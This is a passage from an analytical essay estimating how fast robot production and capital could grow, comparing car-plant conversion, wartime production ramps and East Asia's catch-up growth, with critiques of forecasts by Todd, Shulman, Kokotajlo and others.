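| Car plants can switch products | Several years in the Second World War | History |
| Converted plants make a billion robots a year | More than 60 million cars a year | Current production, and an assumption that mass carries over |
| People build the first wave | A tenth of work is hand motion | A guess about today's jobs |
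| A robot pays for itself in months | $50,000 against a few hundred thousand a year | Current prices and wages |
| Savings cancel the cost of building fast | Tenfold in each direction | Accounting for the cost, judgement for the savings |
| Robots later double in months | No single figure | Expected cost reductions |
| Still faster growth is possible | Hours to weeks in living things | Physical limits |

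Shulman says that someone who believed manufacturing, robotics and solar power were already close to their limits could argue for a longer doubling time of one, two or four years. His fast figures describe what would be possible, and he hopes that people would choose to go slower. He suggests that even someone strongly in favour of growth might accept an economy that doubled every year instead of every month if this left more time to manage the risks.

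### Todd's calculation

Todd starts with world production of about 90 million cars a year at about 1,500 kg each, or 135 billion kg. At 80 kg a robot, that is enough material for 1.7 billion robots. He assumes that factories would be half as efficient at making robots, which leaves about 0.84 billion a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the industry could reach it in perhaps under five years. Shulman's figure of 60 million cars would give only 0.56 billion on the same assumptions.

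Companies would convert car plants only if people wanted the robots, and much of Todd's article explains why people would. When he wrote it, humanoids cost about $100,000 each and manufacturers made perhaps 10,000 a year. A thousandfold increase in production is ten doublings, which would cut the cost to about $10,000 at his learning rate of 20% per doubling.

The result depends heavily on that 20%. The table applies that figure and both ends of his range for other industries to his starting price, then spreads the cost over the three years of continuous work he assumes a robot lasts.

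| Fall in cost per doubling | Cost after a thousandfold increase | Hardware cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $60,000 | $2.30 |
| 20% | $10,700 | $0.41 |
| 40% | $600 | $0.02 |

Even the slowest of these rates makes robot hardware cheap by rich-country standards, and the wartime rate for total costs, 4% per doubling, would give a similar result. Demand in these countries therefore doesn't depend on the exact learning rate, as long as the robots can do the work. Todd adds about three cents an hour for electricity and a third of the purchase price each year for maintenance, which doubles the hardware cost. Running the AI might cost as much as $10 an hour at first, at the prices of the time, but he expects this to become negligible within six years. At costs under $1 an hour, he thinks buyers could soon want a billion robots a year, and eventually perhaps ten billion. He expects lower demand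 if the robots perform badly.

One LessWrong reader thought the repair bill would be far higher. A car running 20 hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years, while an average American drives 45,000, so it would need about 22 times the maintenance. The reader put this at 220% of the purchase price each year. For a $10,000 robot that is about $2.50 an hour, still low compared with a rich-country wage. Todd replied that his estimate of hardware costs might be too low by a factor of two. High maintenance would affect the growth estimate more than the hourly cost, because factories can't use the same capacity to make both spare parts and new robots.

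Todd also considers what happens if car factories can't make robots. He notes that Tesla more than doubled its car production in many years. If robot production doubled every year, going from 10,000 robots to a billion would take 17 years. Todd says many large companies have sustained growth of 30% a year, which he treats as a lower bound, and at that rate it would take 44 years. Reaching a billion in five years would require production to rise tenfold every year, while American aircraft output rose 3.2-fold in its best wartime year. Replying to Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who had guessed at tenfold growth for a couple of years, Todd accepted that wartime industry hadn't sustained that rate for five years.

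None of these figures includes help from AI. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would speed things up two- to tenfold. Such AI could manage construction, and the first robots could work on new factories day and night. This would cut his 17 years to between 1.7 and 8.5 years, and five years to between six months and two and a half years. Todd offers no calculation for the speed-up, though it affects the answer as much as whether car plants can be converted.

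A LessWrong reader argued for a large speed-up, saying that SpaceX seems to move about five times as fast as Blue Origin, so bottlenecks can't be as rigid as people assume. The comparison does suggest that management matters a great deal. But SpaceX is one company buying from a much larger economy, and speeding up all of its suppliers fivefold at once would be much harder.

### Is a kilogram of car worth a kilogram of robot?

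Shulman and Todd both measure a factory's output by weight, which makes much more sense for a steel mill than for a plant that mainly assembles thousands of parts from other companies.

Todd's prices indicate how strong the assumption is. Based on Shulman's revenue figures, the car industry takes in about $33,000 per car, or $22 a kilogram. A $100,000 humanoid costs $1,250 a kilogram. Todd suggests that robots might eventually cost $2,000, or $25 a kilogram, partly because they contain about a tenth as much material as a car. At that price, a robot's joints and sensors would cost about as much per kilogram to make as car bodies and engines.

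A commenter on Todd's article said that the factory is rarely the bottleneck. Car plants depend on suppliers of motors, pumps and seats, which have suppliers of their own, and a storm or a shortage of memory chips at any level can stop the assembly line. Converting the final plant would still leave all of these suppliers to convert.

The same reader thought robots were much harder to make than cars, which can tolerate small errors in how parts fit. In this reader's view, the closest existing products were medical robots and the chambers used in chip manufacturing, which cost around $3 million each and are still largely handmade. Each finished robot would also need calibration, because small errors in many joints add up. The reader estimated that going from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years.

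That estimate assumes a very complex robot, with 240 independent movements. Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 reducers, the gears between a motor and a joint, in a typical humanoid. They note that Tesla's current robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, so the more complex robot isn't absurd, but they think warehouse work and light manufacturing don't need such hands. On LessWrong, another reader noted that cars and robots both contain batteries, chips, electric motors and sensors, and that Tesla is already developing a humanoid. Students had also built a remotely operated robot, with about $30,000 of parts, that could cook a meal and fold laundry.

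A car company could switch to some robot parts more easily than others. Other industries already mass-produce batteries, cameras, standard bearings and power electronics, according to McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins*, though robot makers would still have to integrate and certify them. Other parts would need more extensive changes. Precision reducers are scarcer still. Denain and Rivière estimate that current world output is enough for only about half a million humanoids a year.

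Todd answered several similar points in *Once robots can do physical jobs*. One reader said that people would still want cars, and would pay more for them if fewer plants made them. Todd replied that converting half the factories would still give half a billion robots a year. Another reader suggested that robot materials might need twice as much processing per kilogram as car materials, and some small parts ten times as much. Todd agreed that he should have included a factor of two, but said that he was estimating only to the nearest power of ten, that lighter parts are apparently easier to handle, and that many robots would weigh less than 100 kg or not be humanoid. Converting only half the factories and doubling the processing per kilogram would together reduce 0.84 billion robots to about 0.2 billion.

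He also passed on a suggestion that a billion robots a year would need ten times the world's current lithium production, which looks too high. Denain and Rivière put battery production at about 2 billion kWh a year, enough to give each of a billion robots a 2 kWh battery, roughly what a current humanoid carries. At the 0.3 kW that Todd gives for Tesla's robot, that battery would last less than seven hours, so a robot working around the clock without plugging in would need three or four. Some of the batteries could be ones that would otherwise have gone into electric cars made at the converted plants.

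Comparing factory floor space casts more doubt on Todd's figure of a billion robots a year. Denain and Rivière estimate that car plants make about 0.1 vehicles a year per square foot. For humanoids, they use RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the American company Agility aims to make 10,000 robots a year. Assuming it reaches 60% of that target, they calculate that it would make 0.09 robots a year per square foot. A robot plant would therefore make about as many machines as a car plant of the same size, even though a robot weighs about a nineteenth as much as a car. The floor space that now makes 90 million cars a year would make about 80 million humanoids, roughly a tenth of Todd's figure.

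This check also has weaknesses. RoboFab made only an estimated 150 to 500 robots a year when Denain and Rivière wrote, so even the discounted target is unproven. A mature robot industry might also do much better than that target, since car plants use a lot of space to press, weld and paint large bodies, steps that robots barely need. But Todd's number requires about ten times as many robots per square foot as Agility's discounted target, and neither he nor Shulman gives a reason to expect that.

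Eighty million robots a year would still add the equivalent of about 340 million people to the workforce if they worked around the clock. But they wouldn't overtake human workers within a year, as Shulman expects them to.

### After the car plants

A converted car industry would produce robots at a high rate, but the rate wouldn't keep rising. If the plants reached Todd's 0.84 billion robots a year and each robot lasted three years, as he assumes, there would be 0.84 billion robots after the first year, 1.7 billion after the second and 2.5 billion after the third. From then on, all new robots would replace worn-out ones. If the plants made 80 million robots a year instead, the number would level off at about 240 million. To grow further, the industry would need new factories.

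The wartime record doesn't help estimate how fast production would grow after the car factories are converted, because the car companies made war goods for a few years, then switched back, and never had to double their capacity repeatedly. An industrial explosion depends on how quickly machines can build another industry of the same size.

Todd says that building new factories could take significantly longer than converting existing ones, and gives about two years for a large Tesla plant. Denain and Rivière estimate that companies in China could build a new plant about as fast as an American company can refit an old one, so the difference may be small there. Conversion would therefore save the most time in Western countries, and would save it only once.

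They also estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, and about 40,000 construction workers to build them. At that ratio, a billion a year would take 2,000 factories and 4 million workers. Finding that many workers is feasible, and Shulman's AI-guided labourers could help. Equipping the factories with machinery and finding parts for them would be harder.

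A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects a slower expansion, with 10 to 20 years between the first robot that can fully replace a person and 100 million or a billion affordable ones. The participant compares this to Waymo, whose self-driving cars basically work but which still needs years to build up its fleet and get regulatory approval. Todd's estimate of 17 years without car plants falls within the 10-to-20-year range. Todd and Shulman expect AI to shorten the time by managing the work. Waymo has had to expand with human managers, so its pace is weak evidence against them.

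## How fast would robot output grow if it followed wartime rates?

If robot makers expanded as fast as the tank and fighter-plane factories of the Second World War, their yearly output would double every five and a half to thirteen months. Denain and Rivière base their forecast partly on those factories. They work out how much a sudden jump in demand sped up each industry, then apply that speed-up, rather than the wartime rates themselves, to the growth of today's robot makers. For humanoids this gives 10 to 30 million robots a year three years after the jump. Their separate count of factories and parts lowers that to 5 to 10 million.

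In this scenario, robots soon become able to do most manual work, and buyers want as many as manufacturers can make, whatever the price. People still manage the scale-up, rather than superintelligent AI, and the new robots don't yet build factories or other robots.

### What robot makers produced in 2025

The table gives their estimates for 2025. The doubling times are for growth from 2022 to 2025, and the last column converts them into annual production multipliers.

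| Robot | Output in 2025 | Output doubling time | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 4.0 |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months | 2.3 |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 1.29 |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months | 1.22 |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months | 1.09 |

Denain and Rivière trust the quadruped trend more than the humanoid one. Customers buy quadrupeds for inspection, security and surveillance, and Chinese manufacturers have cut prices to less than a tenth of what the American firm Boston Dynamics charges. The cheapest now cost about $1,600.

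Most humanoids go to research or marketing. Unitree, the largest quadruped maker, also sells humanoids. Its share prospectus reports a growing group of commercial customers, most of whom seem to have the robots dance, according to Lily Ottinger in ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here*. A good demonstration also doesn't mean that sales for real work are close. Rivière and Denain (2026) warn in *Where Autonomy Works* that a robot may fail in everyday use at a task that looks solved on video.

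If humanoid output kept doubling every six months, it would reach 16 million a year in 2030 even without a shock, which is within the range they forecast with one. They think this trend won't last. In their scenario, growth slows to a doubling every nine months, and manufacturers are making about 200,000 humanoids a year when the shock begins at the end of 2027.

### How much demand shocks sped up production

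Denain and Rivière compare the annual production multiplier before and after six demand shocks, which are sudden, large rises in the amount of a good that buyers want. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their figures.

| Case | Before | After | After divided by before | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | 5.4 months |
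| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 | 8.1 months |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 | 5.6 months |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 16 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 | 13 months |
| Small drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 30 months |

They conclude that shocks speed up growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 "in the most comparable cases". That range covers fighters, shells and both kinds of tank. It leaves out rubber, whose growth sped up far more, and drones, whose growth sped up less.

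The term "speed-up" can be misleading because the factor applies to the yearly growth multiplier, not the doubling time. When American fighter production went from doubling every 37 months to every 8 months, its doubling time fell by a factor of more than four, but its yearly multiplier rose only 2.24-fold.

Synthetic rubber may be a closer comparison for humanoid robots than shells are, because current humanoid output is also nearly nothing next to a goal of tens of millions a year. The United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry before the war, and building one took four years and enormous sums of government money. That low starting point is also a good reason to exclude rubber, since any growth from nearly nothing looks explosive.

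The table's multiplier of 1.32 a year looks wrong for FPV drones, the small aircraft that a pilot steers through a camera feed. Denain and Rivière also say that production of these drones went from improvised workshops to more than 2 million a year, which growth of 32% a year could hardly have achieved. The row may describe the wider market, since 1.32 is close to the 1.29 they give for drones of every kind. If so, the true figure for FPV drones would probably be near the top of the table.

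The multipliers also average over years of uneven growth. American tank output grew about 4.6-fold a year on average between 1940 and 1943, close to the 4.47 in the table, but it rose about fourteenfold from 1940 to 1941 and by less than a fifth from 1942 to 1943. An average like this suits a three-year forecast but isn't evidence that growth would continue at the same pace in a fourth year.

### Redoing the calculation

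Output of quadruped robots doubles every ten months, so it grows 2.3-fold in a year. If a shock raised that annual multiplier by a factor of 1.4, output would grow 3.2-fold a year and double every 7.1 months. If the factor were 2.2, output would grow 5.1-fold a year and double every 5.1 months. Denain and Rivière give a doubling time of 5 to 8 months.

They put the more mature types at 10 to 16 months, a narrower range than the same calculation gives.

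| Robot | Multiplier now | Multiplier after a shock | Doubling time after a shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 1.29 | 1.8 to 2.8 | 8 to 14 months |
| Wheeled robots | 1.22 | 1.7 to 2.7 | 8 to 16 months |
| Robotic arms | 1.09 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 10 to 20 months |

If humanoid robot output doubles every nine months, it grows 2.5-fold a year, and a shock would raise that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold. At those higher rates, output would grow 44-fold to 170-fold over three years, from 200,000 robots a year at the end of 2027 to between 9 and 34 million a year at the end of 2030. This is close to the published range of 10 to 30 million.

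That result depends heavily on the nine-month doubling time, which assumes that growth in an unusual market will slow by a certain amount. If humanoid output were doubling once a year when the shock came, the same speed-up would give 4 to 17 million. If it were still doubling every six months, as it is now, the speed-up would give 35 to 136 million. The choice of baseline affects the result more than the choice of wartime case.

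### Using the wartime rates as they are

The simpler procedure is to assume that robot output would grow as fast as wartime output did, however fast robot output was growing before. Excluding rubber, growth rates in the Second World War cases range from 1.91 a year for Soviet tanks to 4.47 a year for American tanks. The table starts both procedures from an output of 200,000 humanoids a year.

| Procedure | Yearly multiplier | Humanoids a year, end of 2030 |
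|---|---|---|
| Speed-up of 1.4 on nine-month doubling | 3.5 | 9 million |
| Speed-up of 2.2 on nine-month doubling | 5.5 | 34 million |
| Soviet tank rate | 1.91 | 1.4 million |
| US fighter rate | 2.8 | 4.4 million |
| US tank rate | 4.47 | 18 million |

For humanoids, the direct rates are easier to defend than the speed-up procedure, which assumes that growth before a shock carries over into growth after it. This is somewhat plausible, because a fast-growing industry has suppliers and managers who are used to expanding quickly. But humanoid makers are now growing by selling to laboratories and event organisers, and that growth may have little to do with how fast they could supply warehouses.

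The speed-up procedure also produces faster growth than any of the six industries achieved. At the upper end, humanoid output rises 5.5-fold a year for three years, whereas even rubber output grew only 4.65-fold a year. Applying rubber's speed-up of 4.65 to nine-month doubling would give about 320 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, while applying its actual growth rate would give 20 million.

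There is also little evidence that a fast-growing industry speeds up by the same factor as a slow one. Three of the four cases behind the 1.4 to 2.2 range had growth multipliers of 1.32 or less before the shock. Only American tank production was growing at a rate close to that of humanoid robots, and in that case the two procedures give similar results, 17 or 18 million.

Wartime growth rates are less plausible for mature types of robot. Tank and aircraft makers in the war started from hundreds or thousands of units a year, while companies already sell 33 million wheeled robots. Nobody has shown that an industry of that size can grow 4.47-fold in a year. Applying a speed-up to its slow current growth gives more believable numbers.

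### What factories and parts would allow

Denain and Rivière then turn from history to what would limit production. The first limit is the time needed to build new factories, usually 10 to 12 months even in China, which builds them fastest. After a shock at the end of 2027, companies would therefore spend much of 2028 building, leaving about two years of production at full speed before the end of 2030.

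Finding workers looks like a smaller problem. Factories making 10 million humanoids a year would need between 40,000 and 120,000 workers, most without advanced skills, and companies could train them while building the factories.

Dividing the world's yearly output of each component by the number one robot needs shows which parts would run out first. The scarcest are the reducers in the joints. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, and a humanoid needs six, mostly for load-bearing joints such as the thighs. They also make about 2 million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, and a humanoid needs four. At these rates, the supply of either type would limit production to about half a million humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any reducers.

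| Part | Humanoids a year that current world output could supply |
|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 |
| Strain wave reducers (wrists and fingers) | 1,000,000 |
| Torque sensors | 1,250,000 |
| High-resolution encoders, which measure joint position | 1,250,000 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1,500,000 |
| Servo motors | 4,545,000 |

Every figure in the table is below 5 million, so making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year would require more of every part, including ten to twenty times as many planetary reducers. Denain and Rivière think their figures for parts other than reducers are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about their output.

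Denain and Rivière are fairly optimistic about reducers. Makers work to tolerances of micrometres and don't need the clean rooms that chip factories do. Chinese firms accept lower margins than the established Japanese ones and are close to their suppliers and customers, so they can improve designs quickly. Existing plans would double output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, enough for 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. Under a demand shock, Denain and Rivière think a 10- to 30-fold increase is plausible, enough for 5 to 15 million a year.

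Their forecast for humanoids depends largely on that 10- to 30-fold increase, which is a judgement. The closest wartime comparison is probably machine tools, which also require precise metalworking. American machine-tool sales rose about 6.5-fold between 1939 and 1942. If reducer output grew as much from today's level, it would be enough for just over 3 million humanoids a year, the top of the range they call clearly achievable. But machine-tool makers ran out of orders, so they may not have reached their limit.

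The next table sets the two kinds of estimate side by side, as yearly rates at the end of 2030.

| Robot | From past shocks | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 10–30 million | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
| Quadrupeds | 15–60 million | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 150–600 million | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

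For drones, the estimates from past shocks and from counting parts largely agree, because small workshops can assemble drones before anyone builds a large factory, and production of propellers, the main constraint, is fairly easy to increase. For legged robots, counting parts gives much lower figures. The direct wartime rates did better for humanoids. Their range of 1.4 to 18 million includes both the achievable and the plausible figures, and the fighter-plane rate gives 4.4 million, which falls between the two.

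Ten million robots a year would be about a hundredth of the billion that Todd thinks converted car plants could make. Growing another hundredfold would take three more years at the American tank rate, four and a half at the fighter rate or seven at the Soviet rate. Output would then reach a billion robots a year six to ten years after the shock, if wartime growth could last about twice as long as it did in the war.

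### Is war too fast a guide, or too slow?

Denain and Rivière say it's unclear whether robot output would grow faster or slower than output did in their cases. A machine that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth far more than any product in their table, so manufacturers could raise more capital and would have stronger reasons to remove obstacles. Output might therefore grow faster than it did in wartime. But robot buyers can't order whole industries to change what they make, as wartime governments could.

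The shell case suggests that this authority matters a lot. The United States and the European Union badly wanted more artillery shells after Russia invaded Ukraine, but they didn't close car plants to get them. Output grew 1.7-fold a year, more slowly than in any of the Second World War cases. But the shell market is small, and shell makers had reason to fear that orders would stop when the war ended. A company selling robots to factories and warehouses would worry less about that.

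Some product ramps in peacetime have matched the wartime rates without government direction. Output of quadruped robots is already growing faster than Soviet tank output did, and Denain and Rivière report that robotic lawn mower output is growing by more than 300% a year. These are small industries, where a few new production lines can double the total. Robotic arms are further along. Their output was already close to hundreds of thousands a year in the 1990s, then levelled off for a long time until China's industrial expansion set off a new wave of growth in the 2010s.

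### Kokotajlo's guess and the *AI 2027* build-up

Daniel Kokotajlo made a rougher wartime estimate in January 2025, in a comment on the LessWrong version of Todd's article. He imagined a world without advanced AI in which everyone believed, as in a war, that humanoid robots were the key to victory. After a quick look at the data, he thought combat aircraft production had risen tenfold in one to two years and then roughly doubled each year. He tentatively suggested that humanoid output could go from 10,000 a year to a billion in five years.

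The wartime pattern he described, one tenfold rise followed by yearly doubling, would turn 10,000 robots into about 1 or 1.5 million after five years, not a billion. According to official counts, he was about right on the early surge, as American military aircraft output rose ninefold between 1939 and 1941, but growth then slowed much more than he supposed. Output in 1944 was 46 times that of 1939, and the same increase would take 10,000 robots to 460,000.

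Kokotajlo guessed that with superintelligent AI in charge, the world could reach a billion humanoids a year within about a year. He imagined an AI that studied the records of car and robot companies for a week, then produced a plan for refitting factories to make a million robots a year, which might take six months to carry out. He also proposed speeding up human scale-ups about fivefold and treating the result as the slowest case worth considering under superintelligence. His one-year estimate is his five-year estimate for people sped up fivefold, so if a billion is too high for people, their estimate doesn't support the one for AI. Speeding up the wartime aircraft record fivefold would give 460,000 robots after a year.

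Three months later, Kokotajlo and several co-authors published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent at the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028 to speed their military build-up. AI plans new factories there, and most regulations are waived. Displaced workers come for the high pay and follow detailed instructions that the AI gives them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new production capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of 2028 the zones produce a million new robots a month. That is a rate of 12 million a year, about an eightieth of what Kokotajlo had guessed for the first year.

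AI 2027 compares the conversion of factories to robot production with the wartime conversion of car factories to planes and tanks, but describes a faster process. In a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the conversion would happen about five times as fast as in wartime. They consider this a reasonable guess if a million superintelligences ran the process, but say they are very uncertain.

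That assumption implies roughly a million robots a month. If manufacturers were making 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027, as Denain and Rivière assume, output would have to grow 60-fold during 2028 to match the scenario. Five years of wartime growth packed into one would achieve this if output multiplied by 2.3 in each of the five years, a rate between those of Soviet tanks and American fighters. If the zones didn't start until the middle of the year, the rate would have to exceed that of American tanks. In either case, the makers of planetary reducers would have to increase output 24-fold in a year, unless the AI designed robots that needed fewer of them. The wartime record is not evidence that growth would be five times as fast.

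AI 2027 estimates that the economy of the zones would double in about a year if it were fully autonomous, and faster while it could trade with the ordinary economy. It supports this long-run pace with a calculation about Tesla's Shanghai plant rather than with wartime rates. The plant makes 750,000 cars a year at about two tons each, or 1.5 million tons. The Empire State Building weighs 365,000 tons and has a bit over 60% of the plant's floor area, so scaling up by floor area puts the plant at less than 600,000 tons. It would then make its own weight in cars in under five months.

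This is weak support for a yearly doubling, because an economy that reproduced itself would also have to copy the mills, mines and parts factories that supply the plant. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect the robots to build their own mines and chemical plants before shortages slow growth, but their calculation leaves out the weight of that equipment.

The AI Futures Project's later scenario, *AI 2040*, puts superintelligence in 2030 unless governments intervene. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction, so it doesn't revise the wartime comparison, but it does change when any build-up would probably start.

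### The slower view

In Asterisk's interview, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a fully capable prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. His evidence is Waymo and Starship, whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches on pavements at four miles an hour. Lee visited a Starship site six years before the interview and thought the robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but its robots are still not everywhere.

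Lee isn't sure why. He suggests that Starship needed time to make the robots more reliable and easier to repair, that people still had to look after them, and that the profit on each delivery was small. These all limit how many robots customers want at a given price. Starship's experience is therefore good evidence that a working robot may not bring a demand shock, but we can learn little from it about how fast factories could respond to one.

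His 10 to 20 years is also faster than it sounds. If the world began with 10,000 robots that could do everything a person can, reaching 100 million would take just over 13 doublings, and reaching a billion would take between 16 and 17. Over 10 to 20 years, that is one doubling every 9 to 18 months for 100 million robots and every 7 to 14 months for a billion. The wartime doubling times of 5.5 to 13 months overlap with both ranges. Much of the disagreement is over when to start counting, since Denain and Rivière assume that robots can already do the work and that buyers want them.

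In the same interview, Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, pressed Lee on whether he would extrapolate the trend if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that production and cost become predictable once production has started to ramp up. But he thought repairs would remain a problem, because a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying, however many a factory can make.

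Lee also doubts that buyers would want humanoids in such numbers. For most jobs, he argues, a simpler machine bolted to the floor can do 90% of the work more cheaply, with a person to bring it parts. He expects automation to spread mainly that way, with people doing the last few percent. If he is right, the wartime rates might apply to robotic arms and wheeled machines while humanoid output stayed small. Growth in robotic arms, at 9% a year, has not yet reached those rates.

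Cotra thinks software limits current robots more than their bodies do. If so, better AI could make robots already in production useful without new hardware, and demand might jump very quickly. Cotra and Lee agreed to watch the number of humanoids, what they can do, and what they cost to buy and repair, which matters most to Lee. Lee said that a rapid rise in numbers, even of mediocre robots, would be a sign that he was wrong. Humanoid output has risen about fourfold a year since 2022, but robots bought for research and dancing don't settle whether he is wrong.

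## What does East Asia's catch-up growth show about how fast an economy can build capital?

American war plants expanded for about four years and drew workers and steel from the rest of the economy. East Asia's catch-up growth involved whole economies and lasted much longer. Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and China each grew by about 9% or 10% a year for roughly two decades or more, doubling their output every seven or eight years. No large economy has grown faster for as long.

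| Economy | Period | Output growth per year | Output doubling time | Highest reinvestment share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1955–73 | 9% | 8.0 years | over 35% |
| South Korea | 1966–90 | 10.3% | 7.1 years | nearly 40% |
| Taiwan | 1966–90 | 9.4% | 7.7 years | about 30% |
| Singapore | 1966–90 | 8.7% | 8.3 years | about 47% |
| China | 1978–2011 | 10% | 7.3 years | about 47% |

The growth rates for South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore come from Alwyn Young's 1995 article *The Tyranny of Numbers*. The South Korean and Taiwanese rates exclude farming, which grew more slowly. The other figures are rounded official statistics. Even in their best years, South Korea and China grew by only about 15%, a rate that would double output in five years.

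These countries reinvested far more of their output than rich Western countries, which usually invest 20% to 25%. Singapore's share rose from 11% in the 1960s to more than 40% in the 1980s, partly because its government forced people to save. By 1984, workers and employers together had to pay the equivalent of half of each wage into a state savings fund. In China, household consumption fell to little more than a third of output around 2010.

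Capital therefore grew even faster than output. By Young's figures, it grew 11.5% a year in Singapore, 12.3% in Taiwan and 13.7% in South Korea, doubling every five or six years. Estimates for Japan and China are around 10%, but less certain.

### Where the growth came from

Growth accounting divides an economy's growth among its causes. An economist measures how fast capital and labour grew, works out how much extra output they should have produced, and attributes the rest to total factor productivity. The usual formula is

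**output growth = *a* × capital growth + (1 − *a*) × labour growth + total factor productivity growth**

The weight *a* is capital's share of national income. Income shares can serve as weights in a competitive economy, where capital and labour each earn what they add to output, as the New York Fed (2023) explains in a technical note on China.

Young estimated how much capital, labour and productivity each contributed to growth in four economies. In Singapore, output grew 8.7% a year. Capital received about 49% of income and grew 11.5% a year, which accounts for 5.6 points of that growth. Labour received the other 51% and grew 5.7% a year, which accounts for 2.9 points. That leaves about 0.2 points for productivity.

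| Economy | Output | Capital | Labour | Capital's share of income | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 37% | 2.3% |
| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.7% | 11.5% | 5.7% | 49% | 0.2% |
| South Korea, 1966–90 | 10.3% | 13.7% | 6.4% | 30% | 1.7% |
| Taiwan, 1966–90 | 9.4% | 12.3% | 4.9% | 26% | 2.6% |

Labour grew fast because more people took jobs, many left farms for factories, and workers became better educated, which Young counts as extra labour. After accounting for all this, he found that productivity in these economies had grown no faster than in many Western and Latin American countries. In manufacturing alone, productivity grew 3% a year in South Korea and fell 1% a year in Singapore.

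Paul Krugman's 1994 *Foreign Affairs* article *The Myth of Asia's Miracle* drew on Young's early results and compared Singapore with the Soviet Union, which had also grown fast for a while by employing more people and building more plants. Between 1966 and 1990 the employed share of Singapore's population rose from 27% to 51%. That share couldn't double again, and neither could the share of output Singapore invested, so Krugman expected growth to slow. He thought Japan was different because its efficiency had also risen quickly. Japan's growth slowed anyway, from about 9% a year before 1973 to about 4% in the years that followed.

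Chang-Tai Hsieh challenged the Singapore result in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?* (2002), using wages and returns on capital instead of quantities of machines and workers. If a country adds capital much faster than labour and its technology stands still, the return on capital should fall. Young's figures imply a steep fall in Singapore, but Hsieh found that returns stayed about constant. His estimate of annual productivity growth was over two percentage points higher than the standard one for Singapore and about one point higher for Taiwan. His results for South Korea and Hong Kong were close to Young's. Singapore's national accounts may overstate investment, which could explain the gap there.

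The dispute matters for AI because robots building robots would add machines and workers. According to Young's figures, these economies grew mostly by adding both. According to Hsieh's, Singapore's growth also depended a good deal on better technology, which building more of the same machines wouldn't provide.

### Why they doubled in seven years and not two

Suppose a country reinvests 40% of its output, has capital worth 2.5 years of output, and loses 5% of that capital to wear each year. Reinvestment adds 16% to the capital stock and wear removes 5%, so capital grows 11% a year and doubles in about 6 years. In South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore, output grew somewhat more slowly than capital and took seven or eight years to double.

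Doubling in two years requires capital to grow by about 35% a year. Without more productive machines, the country would have to reinvest 99% of its output. Doubling in one year would take 186% of output, which is impossible. Saving more can't produce an industrial explosion unless each unit of capital also produces much more.

| Reinvestment share | Capital, in years of output | Wear per year | Capital growth | Doubling time |
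|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2.5 | 5% | 11% | 6.3 years |
| 60% | 2.5 | 5% | 19% | 3.6 years |
| 99% | 2.5 | 5% | 35% | 2.0 years |
| 40% | 1.0 | 5% | 35% | 2.0 years |
| 40% | 1.0 | 15% | 25% | 2.8 years |
| 40% | 0.5 | 5% | 75% | 0.9 years |

AI-run production could change all three terms, and output per unit of capital probably matters most. It fell in East Asia as equipment per worker grew. On Young's figures, capital per unit of output about doubled in Singapore and Taiwan over 24 years, and rose somewhat more in South Korea. If factories could also make the workers, labour would keep up with machines and output per unit of capital could stop falling.

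Output per unit of capital might also rise. A plant that runs one eight-hour shift on weekdays is idle for about three-quarters of the week, and robots could run it all night. The gain would be smaller in steel mills and chip factories, which already run around the clock. East Asian investment also built many homes, offices and schools, and an economy growing by adding robots would need fewer of these.

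The reinvestment share could rise as well. Singapore and China have each put nearly half their output into capital for years in peacetime, far above the fifth or less that Binder's figures imply for the world today. No country has gone much further, though doing so might be easier in an automated economy. If output grew tenfold while the population stayed the same, people could reinvest 90% of it and still consume more than they do now.

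Capital would probably wear out faster, because machines that never stop need replacing sooner. Todd assumes a robot lasts three years, which means it loses about a third of its value each year. In the table, when capital is worth one year of output, raising wear from 5% to 15% a year lengthens the doubling time from 2.0 years to 2.8.

### What writers on AI take from the case

Since East Asia holds the record for fast growth, one might expect forecasts of an industrial explosion to start there. The main ones don't.

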